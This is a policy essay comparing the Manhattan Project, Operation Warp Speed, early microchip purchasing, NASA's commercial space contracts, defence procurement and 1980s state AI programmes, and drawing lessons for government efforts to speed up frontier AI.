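The Manhattan Project also saved time by funding several routes to the same goal at once. In May 1942 its scientific leaders were considering four ways to make material for a bomb. One was to produce plutonium in a reactor. The other three were ways to separate out the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs, using centrifuges, powerful magnets, or a barrier that lets lighter gas molecules through slightly faster. According to the Department of Energy's official history, *Manhattan Project* (2010), the leaders couldn't identify a front-runner, so they recommended pursuing all four.

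They dropped the centrifuge that November, after its parts kept failing in trials. They took the other three methods straight to full-scale plants without the usual pilot stage, and the two uranium plants ran into serious trouble. At the magnetic plant, tanks leaked and coils short-circuited, and the first four production units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The builders of the gas plant spent more than a year without a usable barrier, which had to resist corrosion and contain millions of microscopic holes per square inch.

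Groves responded by having the gas plant enrich uranium partway and send it to the magnetic plant for finishing. The original plan had treated the two plants as alternatives, but neither worked as well as hoped, and it proved useful to have both. By the end of the war, the project had spent about $2.2 billion. Some of that paid for equipment that contractors had to redesign or repair because they had skipped the pilot stage, but Groves thought time was worth more than money and that even a wrong decision was better than none.

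### Wartime priority ratings

The Manhattan Project needed many of the same materials as tanks, ships and aircraft, so money alone could not secure them. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, used a system of priority ratings that required factories to fill higher-rated orders first, even if they had arrived later. Title I of the Defense Production Act gives the government a similar power today.

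In July 1942 the bomb project received a priority rating of AA-3, no better than that of other war construction. When Groves took over in September, he asked the head of the board for the highest rating. According to *Groves takes command*, an article from Los Alamos, the official refused until Groves threatened to tell the president that the project would have to be cancelled. From 26 September the project could assign the top rating, AAA, to orders that justified it. In a 1965 interview published by the Nuclear Museum, James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, called getting this rating a turning point.

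Most orders still had a lower rating. Manhattan District (1947), a history by the army organisation that ran the project, explains that a top rating for everything would have attracted attention. The ordinary rating rose to AA-1 by July 1944, partly to keep up with other programmes' ratings. A priority rating helps only while most other buyers have a lower one. The project also borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead of copper in its magnets.

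### Delays from secrecy

Secrecy let Groves spend money and choose sites with little regard for ordinary politics, but it also hindered the work. The project couldn't tell the agencies that controlled scarce materials why it needed the materials, so it had to set up a special office in Washington to deal with those agencies. Some of the building work at Oak Ridge required workers with special clearance, which made a labour shortage worse.

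The clearest example of one group not knowing what another had achieved involves the US Navy. President Roosevelt had excluded the navy from the bomb project, but a navy scientist, Philip Abelson, was developing another way to enrich uranium, using heat. Groves was not up to date on this work until April 1944, when J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to him about it. Groves then gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant at Oak Ridge with 2,142 of Abelson's separating columns, compared with 100 in the navy's own plant. The new plant's slightly enriched uranium would go to the magnetic plant.

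Better communication might have brought this plant into use sooner, but secrecy explains only part of the delay. Conant and Vannevar Bush, another leader of the project, had received reports on Abelson's method in 1942 and judged it too slow to contribute much. They considered it as a separate route to a bomb, whereas Groves needed it only for an early stage. A secret AI project that kept its teams apart could similarly miss a useful combination of methods.

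### Six vaccines on three platforms

The US health and defence departments launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 to obtain 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's audit, *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), found that the departments had obligated about $13 billion by the end of 2020. They obligated $8.8 billion of this through other transaction agreements, the flexible kind of contract that the Department of Defense later used with OpenAI. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues put the whole programme at $18 billion in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*.

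Like the Manhattan Project, the programme pursued several approaches at once. It supported six vaccines, two on each of three platforms, which are general methods of making vaccines that a company can adapt to a new disease. Moderna and the Pfizer-BioNTech partnership used messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a harmless piece of the virus. No licensed vaccine had used this method. Two other companies used a weakened virus to carry similar instructions, which was also new to licensed vaccines. The last two used purified proteins, as existing hepatitis B vaccines do.

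Spreading six vaccines across three platforms gave the government more protection than backing six companies that all used the same platform. Suppose each vaccine had a 50% chance of working. If the six chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work was 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98%. If the two vaccines on each platform always succeeded or failed together, there were only three independent chances, and the probability fell to 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If all six had used one platform and succeeded or failed together, it would have been 50%.

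### Manufacturing before approval

A vaccine company normally waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, more expensive step. Under Operation Warp Speed, companies started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, so that millions of doses would be ready to ship if a vaccine worked. The doses would be worthless if it failed, and in some cases the government took that financial risk.

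Companies also overlapped the trials. One told GAO that it took three weeks to review its mid-stage results and move towards the final trial, when it might normally have taken six months. Another saved time by choosing a dose with a good chance of success without first finding the smallest one that worked, accepting that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary.

Besides providing money, the government placed priority ratings on 18 supply contracts. The ratings were valuable because one factory was waiting four to 12 weeks for items that used to ship within a week. Army engineers oversaw factory expansions, and officials helped foreign technicians get visas faster.

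Manufacturing still fell behind the original goal. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to deliver by the end of March. There were too few trained managers and factories able to fill sterile vials, and more funding could not immediately fix the shortage.

### Moderna and Pfizer

Moderna and Pfizer offer a rough comparison of two kinds of contract. According to *Operation Warp Speed*, an online reference page in the You On AI Field Guide, Moderna received nearly $1 billion in development money, while Pfizer received a $2 billion advance purchase commitment. Moderna also sold doses to the government, but public money had already paid for much of its vaccine's development. Pfizer and BioNTech had to finance development from other sources.

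| | DuPont at Hanford | Moderna | Pfizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main support | Cost-plus contract with a $1 fee | Development money | Advance purchase commitment |
| Approximate sum | $350 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Who would bear the cost of failure | Government | Government, for the work it funded | Mostly Pfizer and its partner |
| Result | First reactor running in under 22 months | Vaccine authorised in December 2020 | Vaccine authorised in December 2020 |

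The two vaccines used the same platform and were both about 95% effective in trials. US regulators authorised them about a week apart. This is only weak evidence that the type of contract makes little difference to speed, because the companies were in very different positions. Pfizer, one of the world's largest drug companies, could afford to pay for development before it had a vaccine to sell. Moderna had never brought a product to market, so with only a purchase commitment it would have had to raise the money first, which might have slowed it down.

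The largest AI labs are now more like Pfizer, since they can raise large sums for work that may fail. A small company building AI chips or security tools might be more like Moderna and gain more from development money.

### Credit for the vaccines

The two vaccines received authorisation less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus, much faster than any earlier vaccine. Operation Warp Speed was not the only reason for this speed. The first US trials had begun by the end of March 2020, before the programme existed. All six companies told GAO that their earlier experience with a platform had helped with important steps. One had already completed more than ten animal safety studies on its platform, and Janssen had used its own for an Ebola vaccine.

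According to the audit, overlapping trials sped up development, and early manufacturing and government help with supplies made doses available sooner. The audit does not estimate how long the vaccines would have taken without the programme. The government's commitment to buy Pfizer's vaccine probably had more effect on how many doses Americans got, and how soon, than on when scientists knew the vaccine worked.

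The government relied partly on defence officials with specialised skills. The health department took sole charge of the programme at the beginning of 2022, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2022) found that the department had not dealt with the loss of those officials. A similar programme for AI would need officials who understood data centres, security and model training, and who could stay until the work was finished.

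### A "Warp Speed for AI"

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, called for such a programme in a 2025 Washington Examiner article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*. Its target would be an AI system that could do machine learning research well enough to compress ten years of AI progress into one. The government would define the target and the tests, fund a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups, and coordinate computing power and infrastructure. It would also protect the labs from foreign spies. Laye was certain that the right coordination would achieve the target within a year.

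The US government hasn't tried this, so his prediction is untested. The Genesis Mission, which began four months after his article, shares a few of the features, but it applies AI to many scientific problems instead of aiming for one such system. Laye rejected a full Manhattan Project for AI as infeasible. He cited a workshop of six forecasters and five policy experts, whose participants doubted that the government could manage AI research directly when the best people and teams were in private companies.

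The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed shared four conditions: a defined end product, an urgent government buyer, private investors unwilling to bear the risk, and a high tolerance for waste. Frontier AI meets these conditions much less well.

Officials could tell when they had a bomb or a vaccine. The goal stayed the same even when scientists greatly raised their estimates of how much material a bomb would need. AI has no comparable endpoint, and Laye's proposal doesn't fully solve this, because researchers would have to agree on what counts as ten years of progress. Some narrower AI products are easier to define. For example, officials could test a system for defending public computer networks on weaknesses that the developer hasn't seen.

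The army was the only customer for an atomic bomb, and the US government bought vaccines for the whole country. Frontier labs sell to millions of people and businesses, so a government order has much less influence on what they build. The most eager user of the system Laye describes might be the lab that built it, which could use it to develop its next model. A government purchase commitment would have to compete with the value of that use.

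Private investors would not have built Hanford, since DuPont saw poor odds of success and did not want a future in atomic weapons. Vaccine companies had a potential market, but they didn't normally set up mass production until they knew whether a vaccine worked. AI companies already take this kind of risk by ordering chips and building data centres before they have trained the models that will run on them. The largest now plan to spend more than Epoch AI assumed for an Apollo-sized national project.

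Those companies also tolerate a lot of waste, because several labs spend heavily on overlapping research and expect some of it to fail. The government could still contribute by funding different approaches. If every lab relies on the same basic method, like six vaccines on one platform, another large investment in that method gives little protection against its failure. But an alternative might take years to produce anything useful, so funding one would do more to change the direction of AI research than to speed it up immediately.

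The public is less willing to keep tolerating waste outside an emergency. During the war and the pandemic, most officials agreed that a delay would do more harm than some failed projects. Some people see competition with China as just as urgent, but the government's default preference for fixed-price contracts suggests it still wants companies to bear much of the risk.

### Power, security and hardware

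The comparison works better for some of what AI companies need than for the models themselves. Former US deputy energy secretary Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, argues that the Manhattan Project analogy breaks down because private companies already have most of the investment and intellectual property in AI. But he thinks the institutions the project left behind could help with electricity, security and computing.

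He suggests that power may be the most serious obstacle to AI development, citing a projection that data centres would use 9% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4%. Ylli Bajraktari, president of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, similarly told Defense One (2025) that the United States was short of data centres, electricity grids and fast networks rather than new ideas.

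Electric power is an easy end product to define, because the government can specify a number of gigawatts at a particular place by a certain date. The government also controls many of the permits. The Manhattan Project dealt with a power shortage by building what became the world's largest steam-powered electricity plant at Oak Ridge. But AI companies are already willing to pay for power, so permits and priority orders for turbines would help them more than money would. As in wartime, these orders would help less if every data centre had the same priority rating.

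Protection from state-level spies fits the conditions even better. The draft SL5 standard already describes the end product, the government urgently needs it, and labs have reasons to underinvest in it. Poneman notes that the Department of Energy and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets for almost 80 years. The department's Idaho laboratory also helps competing reactor companies without revealing their designs to one another. This is a useful model for working with rival AI labs. However, a crash programme for security would do more to protect the country's lead than to speed up research.

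The Department of Energy has some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but Poneman points out that it has traditionally developed them in six-year cycles, while Nvidia and AMD now release new AI chips every year. A machine that the government specified today could be far behind commercial systems by the time it was running. Companies already buy the leading chips in huge quantities, so a government purchase commitment would have more effect on a new kind of chip that no commercial customer was yet willing to order.

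## Government as an early buyer: microchips, spaceflight and weapons

In the early 1960s the US government was the main customer for the integrated circuit, a new kind of chip that combined many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Almost no private company would order it then, but it later became the basis of modern computing. This is probably the best example of government purchasing speeding up a technology. The government's record as a buyer of spacecraft is more mixed, and it now waits more than a decade for the weapons it orders.

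### The first market for microchips

Private companies invented the integrated circuit with their own money. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated a working version in 1958 without government funding, although he knew the armed forces wanted smaller electronics, according to the RAND paper *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988). Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor then saw how to mass-produce them. The armed forces were funding other approaches at the time, and the Army alone spent $26 million on one of them, but none produced the integrated circuit.

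Private buyers were sceptical of integrated circuits at first. IBM, the largest private customer of every major chipmaker, decided against using them in its new 360 series of computers. Two government decisions then brought the circuits into large-scale production. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype of its Apollo guidance computer would use them, and the Air Force soon chose them to guide its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Texas Instruments won a contract that autumn to develop 13 custom circuits for the missile. By 1965, according to the Computer History Museum, the Minuteman programme had overtaken Apollo as the largest buyer of integrated circuits.

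| Year | Total sales of integrated circuits | Government purchases | Private purchases | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | Almost none | 100% |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | $1 million | 94% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | $6 million | 85% |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | $22 million | 72% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | $70 million | 53% |
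| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | $130 million | 43% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | $197 million | 37% |

The government bought more every year, but its share fell because private purchases grew much faster. (The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates.) These sums were tiny compared with the national economy, which is one reason studies of Apollo's effect on productivity could miss the benefit.

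Prices fell quickly over the same period. Electronics World (1965) reported that many of the circuits had cost more than $100 at first, which discouraged their use in industrial and consumer products. By November 1965 an industrial customer could buy a simple circuit for a dollar. The two prices may be for different parts, so the price of a comparable circuit may have fallen less than a hundredfold.

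Large government orders helped bring prices down because chipmakers learn how to waste less as they produce more. Suppose the cost of a chip falls by 30% each time total output doubles, and that a chip costs $100 once a company has made 1,000 of them. Ten doublings later, the company has made about a million, and each costs:

$100 × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ $2.80

The early doublings take only small orders, so a buyer willing to pay $100 each for a few thousand chips can do a lot to bring the price down to a level everyone else can afford. The 30% figure is illustrative, but Slomovic describes the industry's learning curve as steep.

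The government also paid companies as work progressed, which gave them cash and reduced their risk. Its engineers told suppliers in detail how the circuits performed. It wanted more than one company to be able to make each part, which spread know-how through the industry. New firms welcomed this because a larger partner could reassure customers about supply.

It is hard to know how much time government purchases saved. Computer makers also needed more reliable electronics, so they would probably have adopted integrated circuits eventually. The government most likely made that market develop sooner.

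### The military as a minor customer

The government's influence shrank as the private market grew. Its share of all semiconductor sales, including older devices such as single transistors, fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. Chipmakers became less willing to supply the armed forces, which wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation and would remain available for the whole life of a weapon.

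The Department of Defense responded in 1979 with a programme to develop very fast chips for military use. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988. The programme met its first target, a fivefold improvement on the best laboratory chips of the time. Intel and some other large commercial manufacturers refused to take part, partly because the programme might impose strict security rules. Companies that joined put in about $300 million of their own money and some of their best engineers, then found that the rules limited what they could sell to anyone else.

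Chipmakers had worried about this from the start. Bell Labs invented the transistor with private money and told the military only a week before the public announcement, because it feared officials would classify the invention.

Staying out of the programme does not seem to have held companies back much. By late 1988 Intel was a few months from unveiling the 80486, a processor with more than a million transistors. General Electric, which was paying for its own version of the military technology, was about a year behind the government's schedule. Slomovic thought, based on the past, that the next breakthroughs might well come from companies serving commercial customers.

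Frontier labs are now in a position closer to Intel's in 1988 than to Texas Instruments' in 1962. They have been much more willing to work with the military than Intel was, probably because supplying a model they have already built takes far less effort than designing a special chip.

### NASA's cargo contracts and the cost of Falcon 9

By the 2000s rockets already had private customers, but NASA was about to retire the Space Shuttle and needed another way to supply the International Space Station. In January 2006 it invited companies to develop their own cargo systems with $500 million of public money. NASA paid them as they reached agreed milestones, and later bought deliveries from them without owning the rockets or spacecraft.

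NASA eventually spent about $800 million on development. *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program*, a study by the NASA cost analyst Zapata, puts NASA's payments to SpaceX at $396 million and SpaceX's own investment at $454 million. The other successful company, Orbital, received $350 million and invested $590 million. A third company, Rocketplane Kistler, dropped out after receiving some early funding, and the milestones kept NASA's loss small.

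Falcon 9, the rocket that SpaceX developed for these deliveries, is famous for costing a tenth of what NASA would have paid. NASA verified that SpaceX spent about $300 million on it, plus about $90 million on Falcon 1, a smaller rocket that contributed some of the technology. NASA's cost model had predicted about $4 billion for a traditional programme, but *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (NASA, 2011) shows how much the estimate depended on analysts' inputs.

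| Estimate | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's original | Traditional development, cost-plus | $3.98 billion |
| NASA's original | More commercial development, still cost-plus | $1.70 billion |
| NASA's revision after visiting SpaceX | Cost-plus | $1.38 billion |
| NASA's revision after visiting SpaceX | Fixed-price, without fee, programme support or contingency | $0.44 billion |
| SpaceX's actual spending | Includes Falcon 1 | About $0.39 billion |

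NASA's analysts learned from the visit that SpaceX was reusing more of Falcon 1 and buying more off-the-shelf parts than they had thought. They also corrected some of the weights. Their revised estimate for a traditional cost-plus contract was almost two-thirds below the original, so the tenfold saving was due as much to a poor first estimate as to the type of contract.

Part of the remaining gap between the $1.38 billion cost-plus estimate and the $0.44 billion fixed-price estimate exists because only the cost-plus figure includes a fee, programme support and a reserve for problems. Without those items, the cost-plus estimate is about $900 million, or twice the fixed-price one. That difference comes from the analysts' assumptions that a fixed-price project would have stable requirements, an efficient team and no government oversight, which lowered the model's cost estimate.

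SpaceX built the rocket remarkably cheaply. It credited its small workforce, few layers of management and practice of doing most of the work itself. It estimated that each dollar paid to a subcontractor bought only 20 to 33 cents' worth of work. A cost-plus contract would have given SpaceX less reason to work this way, and more oversight might have made that harder. But NASA never analysed the saving in detail, so nobody knows how much of it came from the contract and how much from the company.

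The programme was also fairly quick. In an account carried by SpaceNews, SpaceX says Falcon 9 took four years and seven months from the start of design to its first launch. The company's Dragon spacecraft reached the International Space Station in May 2012. By mid-2017 NASA was paying about $89,000 for each kilogram that SpaceX delivered and $135,000 for each kilogram from Orbital, compared with Zapata's estimate of $272,000 for the Shuttle. These figures include the cost of failed launches, which delivered no cargo.

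### SpaceX and Boeing in the crew programme

In 2014 NASA used fixed-price contracts again, this time for spacecraft to carry astronauts to the station. It chose two companies, and their results have been very different.

| | SpaceX (Crew Dragon) | Boeing (Starliner) |
|---|---|---|
| Award in 2014 | $2.6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| First flight with astronauts | 2020 | June 2024 |
| Reported overruns | SpaceX was privately held and did not have to report its costs | About $2 billion by February 2025, which Boeing had to absorb |
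| Position in autumn 2026 | Carries crews regularly for NASA and other customers | Preparing an uncrewed cargo flight for January 2027; next crew planned for mid-2028 |

Boeing received 60% more money than SpaceX but first flew astronauts four years after SpaceX did. Several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it approached the space station in 2024, and NASA decided to bring the capsule home empty. Its two astronauts stayed in orbit for more than nine months instead of the planned eight days or so and returned on a SpaceX capsule, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Still No Date for Starliner's Next Flight*.

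In November 2025, NASA cut its firm order with Boeing from six missions to four and made the other two optional (NASA, 2025). In May 2026 it added six more SpaceX missions, partly because of Boeing's delays, according to a filing quoted by Spaceflight Now (2026). Emily B (2026), in *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, reports that NASA has since restored its ability to fly the two optional missions, and that changes to Starliner's thrusters lowered their temperature by around 100°F in ground tests.

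The form of contract can't explain the difference between the two companies, since both had agreed to bear all of their own overruns (b = 1 in the formula for contract profits). SpaceX's experience is a more likely explanation. It had been flying a cargo version of Dragon for two years when it won the crew award, and had planned to adapt that capsule for crew by adding seats, better life support and an escape system, while Boeing was building a new capsule.

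NASA's investigation of Starliner's 2024 flight found "hardware failures, qualification gaps, leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns", according to Smithsonian Magazine. It also criticised NASA's own oversight, Wattles reported for CNN in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'*. NASA had accepted the spacecraft and put two astronauts on it, so even with a fixed price, the agency still had to judge whether the spacecraft was ready.

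The fixed price protected taxpayers from Boeing's overruns. It was less useful for speed, because a company already losing money on a contract has little financial reason to spend more to finish sooner. Hiring two companies did more to keep astronauts flying. If NASA had relied on Boeing alone, it would still have no American spacecraft carrying crews to the station. Officials couldn't have known in 2014 which company would succeed, and they gave the larger award to Boeing, which struggled.

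### Mergers among weapons makers

The Department of Defense has found it harder to keep several suppliers of major weapons. In autumn 1993 William Perry, then the deputy defense secretary, invited about two dozen defense executives to a dinner at the Pentagon that the industry now calls the "Last Supper". He told them to expect deep and lasting cuts in military spending after the Cold War. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, two decades of mergers turned more than 75 firms into five, which now receive about a third of the department's yearly contract spending.

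With fewer bidders, the department is less able to threaten to buy elsewhere, and a company that expects the next order anyway has less reason to hurry. But the department is often the only possible buyer of a missile or warship, so it can still bargain hard over prices. The mergers also followed large budget cuts, so it is difficult to separate the effect of the mergers from the effect of having fewer new programmes to compete for.

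Major weapon programmes are slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examined 75 of them. The 43 that had already delivered a usable weapon took an average of about 11 years from the start of the programme. Another 17 that had not yet delivered were expected to take an average of more than 12. The second average will probably rise, since it leaves out several programmes so late that they had no current delivery date.

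GAO puts much of the blame on how the department plans its purchases. Officials fix detailed requirements years in advance, and engineers then develop the weapon in a set sequence, so it can be obsolete when it arrives. A programme that started in 2014 and took 12 years would deliver this year, with requirements written before modern language models existed. The Air Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

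The department has tried to speed up its programmes with a separate route for those that should produce a prototype or start production within five years. From 2018 to 2025, 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route began with technology that wasn't ready. One programme, to put new engines in the B-52 bomber, is now expected to take 14 years in total. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with proven technology and reached full production within five years. Starting with proven technology seems to matter much more than calling a programme rapid, which is encouraging for purchases of finished AI models.

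A flexible agreement with a technology company doesn't guarantee a better result. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) cites Microsoft's Army headset as an example of waste in programmes that often fail to deliver anything usable.

### Whether AI suppliers are heading the same way

AI companies have begun to act more like traditional defence contractors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists studied nine companies that had recently received awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. Their spending on defence lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion for work with them in the last fiscal year, but the group includes large technology companies, so much of this may be for services other than AI models.

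Other transaction agreements could also help existing suppliers keep their position, since a successful prototype can lead straight to a production order. Frank Kendall, a former head of Pentagon purchasing, told the Bulletin that such agreements could be abused and could make it hard to hold a contractor to account. The cost of training and the need for security clearances also keep newcomers out.

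Weapons makers merged in the 1990s because they depended on one customer, the Defense Department, which told them it would buy much less. AI companies mostly do not face that pressure. If the department halved its orders for AI models, the frontier labs would lose little revenue. Lauren Dailey, who used to buy technology for the department in Silicon Valley, said in 2021 that it was "not even an important minority buyer" there. AI companies may still merge, but more likely because training costs too much or investors lose confidence.

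New companies are also entering the defence market. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. The department replaced Claude for most of its classified work within months, far faster than it could replace a fighter aircraft or submarine.

Lock-in looks more likely in the software that connects models to military data. The department kept Palantir's Maven system while replacing Claude inside it, and Palantir will now receive long-term funding for Maven. Each new user and data source makes Maven harder to replace, whichever model it runs on. Labs would still have to compete if Palantir let any approved lab connect to Maven, but Palantir could limit the department's choice of models by favouring one lab.

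The long delays of weapons programmes could affect AI in a similar way. A chatbot for office work can change every few months, but a model inside a missile or drone would have to pass the same tests as the rest of the weapon. The armed forces wanted chipmakers to keep supplying old chips for decades, and they might ask labs to support old models too. To avoid this, the department could design weapons so that engineers can replace the model without redesigning everything around it. GAO similarly recommends delivering a basic version of any weapon early and then improving it. Only 16 of the 48 programmes it examined were fully following this approach or planning to.

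### Buying a technology that already has a market

The Apollo and Minuteman orders mattered so much because chipmakers had almost no others. OpenAI's 2025 defence agreement added almost nothing to its revenue. Even from a much larger order, a lab would learn little that it wasn't already learning from other customers. In the chip example, the first buyer could pay for ten doublings of output and cut the unit cost by 97%, whereas a buyer that adds 1% to a product's total output cuts it by only about 0.5%.

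This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of buying early, because government customers can also have unusual needs that teach a company something new. Minuteman's engineers demanded more of a chip than most private buyers did, and the resulting improvements were useful to other buyers too. An equivalent for AI might be a system whose behaviour engineers can check before they rely on it, or one that keeps working when an enemy feeds it false information. Banks and hospitals would benefit from both, but they may not pay enough for a lab to make either a priority. A government that paid a high price for the first few such systems could change the direction of AI research, even though it is a minor customer overall.

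NASA's cargo programme suggests how to buy such a system when companies have some private customers but too few to justify the whole investment. NASA specified the deliveries it needed, paid part of the development cost and let the companies sell their rockets to others. The 1980s military chip programme required specialised products and restricted their commercial use, and some of the best manufacturers stayed away. Frontier labs need the government's money even less than Intel did, so restrictive terms would probably leave the government with suppliers behind the frontier.

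## State-funded AI programmes in the United States, Japan, China and South Korea

In the 1980s, the United States and Japan both ran large programmes that paid companies to advance AI. Private firms spent far less on AI then than they do now. China and South Korea are putting public money into AI today, alongside much larger private investment.

### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA, the Department of Defense's advanced research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly because Japan had just started its own programme. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the initiative over the next decade. It promised machines that could see, understand speech and reason, and it tied the research to three military products: a vehicle that could drive itself across a battlefield, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA set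 dated milestones for each product and expected them to drive the underlying research.

The defence company Martin Marietta built the vehicle. In 1985 it followed a road near Denver for about a kilometre at walking pace, and by 1987 it could reach roughly 20 kilometres an hour on a test road. But shadows and mud could keep it from detecting the road, and it was far from ready to scout a battlefield. The milestones probably made this worse, because Martin Marietta had to put on a convincing demonstration by a fixed date. That gave it good reason to tune simple methods to its own test road instead of trying the less reliable vision software that universities were developing. DARPA ended the demonstrations in 1988.

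The programme relied on expert systems for reasoning. These apply "if-then" rules that programmers write after interviewing specialists. Contractors supplied the Pacific Fleet's headquarters with an expert system that tracked which ships were fit for duty and suggested replacements when a ship dropped out. It saved staff time but fell far short of managing a battle.

The best-known practical success came late. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, contractors quickly built DART, a planning tool that helped the military schedule the movement of troops and equipment. DARPA later claimed that DART had repaid the agency's previous 30 years of spending on AI. But DARPA was judging its own work, and the claim depends on a guess about what the transport would have cost without DART. Still, the planners had a specific problem and could quickly tell whether the software helped, unlike researchers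 pursuing "machine intelligence".

By then DARPA was winding the programme down. Budget cuts had constrained it since the mid-1980s. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought expert systems were little more than clever programming and cut their funding. In the early 1990s the agency shifted its effort to high-performance computing.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

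Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation Computer project in 1982 and spent around $400 million on it over ten years. Companies including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC lent young engineers to a central institute in Tokyo. The project's leaders chose at the outset to use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. The institute designed a logic programming language that could run on many processors at once, and the companies built special computers for it, some with hundreds of processors.

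The computers worked, but few businesses wanted them. Ordinary microprocessors had become much faster and cheaper in the meantime, and they ran the software that businesses already used. If ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, they become about ten times faster in five years. A specialised machine that takes five years to design would therefore have no speed advantage when finished, even if it were ten times as fast as the ordinary computers on sale when the design began. In 1992 the ministry began giving the project's software away, but hardly anyone outside research took it up.

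The US and Japanese governments committed to an idea of how machines would reason before anyone knew whether it would work on a large scale. Most AI today learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. DARPA was more flexible than Japan, since it paid for several competing computer designs, but its products still depended on expert systems continuing to improve. Choosing neural networks in 1982 might have produced work that later researchers could use more directly, but the computers of the time were far too slow for it to have led to a chatbot by 1992.

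The two programmes did train people and build tools, as their defenders point out. DARPA's money supported early parallel computers, speech recognition research and a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University, where work on autonomous vehicles continued long after Martin Marietta's demonstrations ended. In Japan, the engineers returned to their companies with experience of parallel computing. This is a fair defence, but it would apply to almost any well-funded research programme. If training people was the main benefit, the governments could have paid for it without promising battlefield robots or a new generation of computers.

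### Chinese state money and private labs

China's government is heavily involved in AI, yet private companies run the country's leading labs. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which paid for its early research. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, is a start-up whose backers include the internet company Alibaba. The state supports the wider industry. Government venture capital funds buy shares in AI companies, police departments buy their software, and several cities give start-ups vouchers towards the cost of renting computing power.

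Chinese policy also leans towards adoption. The Cairo Review describes the "AI Plus" policy as meant to spread AI across industry, services, science and government, rather than keep it inside a state weapons programme. Policy documents stress recruiting talent, reforming pay and giving companies access to computing, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private firms. According to the essay, this suggests officials know they can't get frontier research simply by ordering it.

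China's government venture capital funds invested $912 billion over a decade, according to City AM's *Why doesn’t the UK government run its own venture capital funds*, though AI is only one of the areas they support. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) compared these funds' investments in AI firms with those of private funds. Private funds cluster in the richer coastal regions, while government funds also operate in poorer ones, often under local officials. The government funds backed firms that had written less software before the investment, but those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds chose.

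Private money also tended to follow public money. Among AI firms that received both, 71% got government money first, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from a Stanford University research centre. The pattern was strongest when a firm had a weak record and its hometown government had invested in it directly. Local officials may know things about such a firm that distant investors can't easily find out, so those investors can treat the government's investment as a recommendation.

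This looks like crowding in, but there are less favourable explanations. Government funds may invest at an earlier stage, and so would usually come first even if private investors ignored them. Investors may also like a firm with a state shareholder because they expect it to win government contracts, whatever they think of its technology. Fast growth is also easier from a low base. A firm that goes from two software products to four has doubled its output, while one that goes from 20 to 30 has grown by half but added five times as many products. The Stanford brief concludes that it is still unclear whether the innovation justifies the sums invested.

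Police procurement has a better-documented effect on what firms produce. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined data on Chinese AI firms, government contracts and local unrest over about a decade. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then produced more new software for both government and commercial customers.

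Starting from unrest makes the argument stronger, because protests give police a reason to buy software that is largely unrelated to whether a particular firm was about to release new products. But the police still choose which firm gets the contract, and may choose one that is already growing. The commercial gain is consistent with the earlier study of data-rich police contracts, in which firms could reuse what they learned from government data. Both studies concern facial recognition, and neither shows that police contracts helped DeepSeek or Moonshot train language models.

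*AI-tocracy* also concludes that AI innovation and authoritarian rule strengthen each other if AI helps the government suppress protest and the government's purchases help AI firms innovate. A contract can then speed up a technology and also push it in a harmful direction.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

The best Chinese models are still months behind the best American ones, and jhallard put the gap at about seven months in early 2026. People explain the gap in different ways, and each implies something different about what a government could do.

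The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese labs have had less computing power than they wanted. They might trail the largest American technology companies even if they could buy any chip, because those companies spend so much. The effects of the chip restrictions and the gap in spending are hard to separate, because investors have less reason to finance a huge data centre if the company can't legally buy the chips to fill it.

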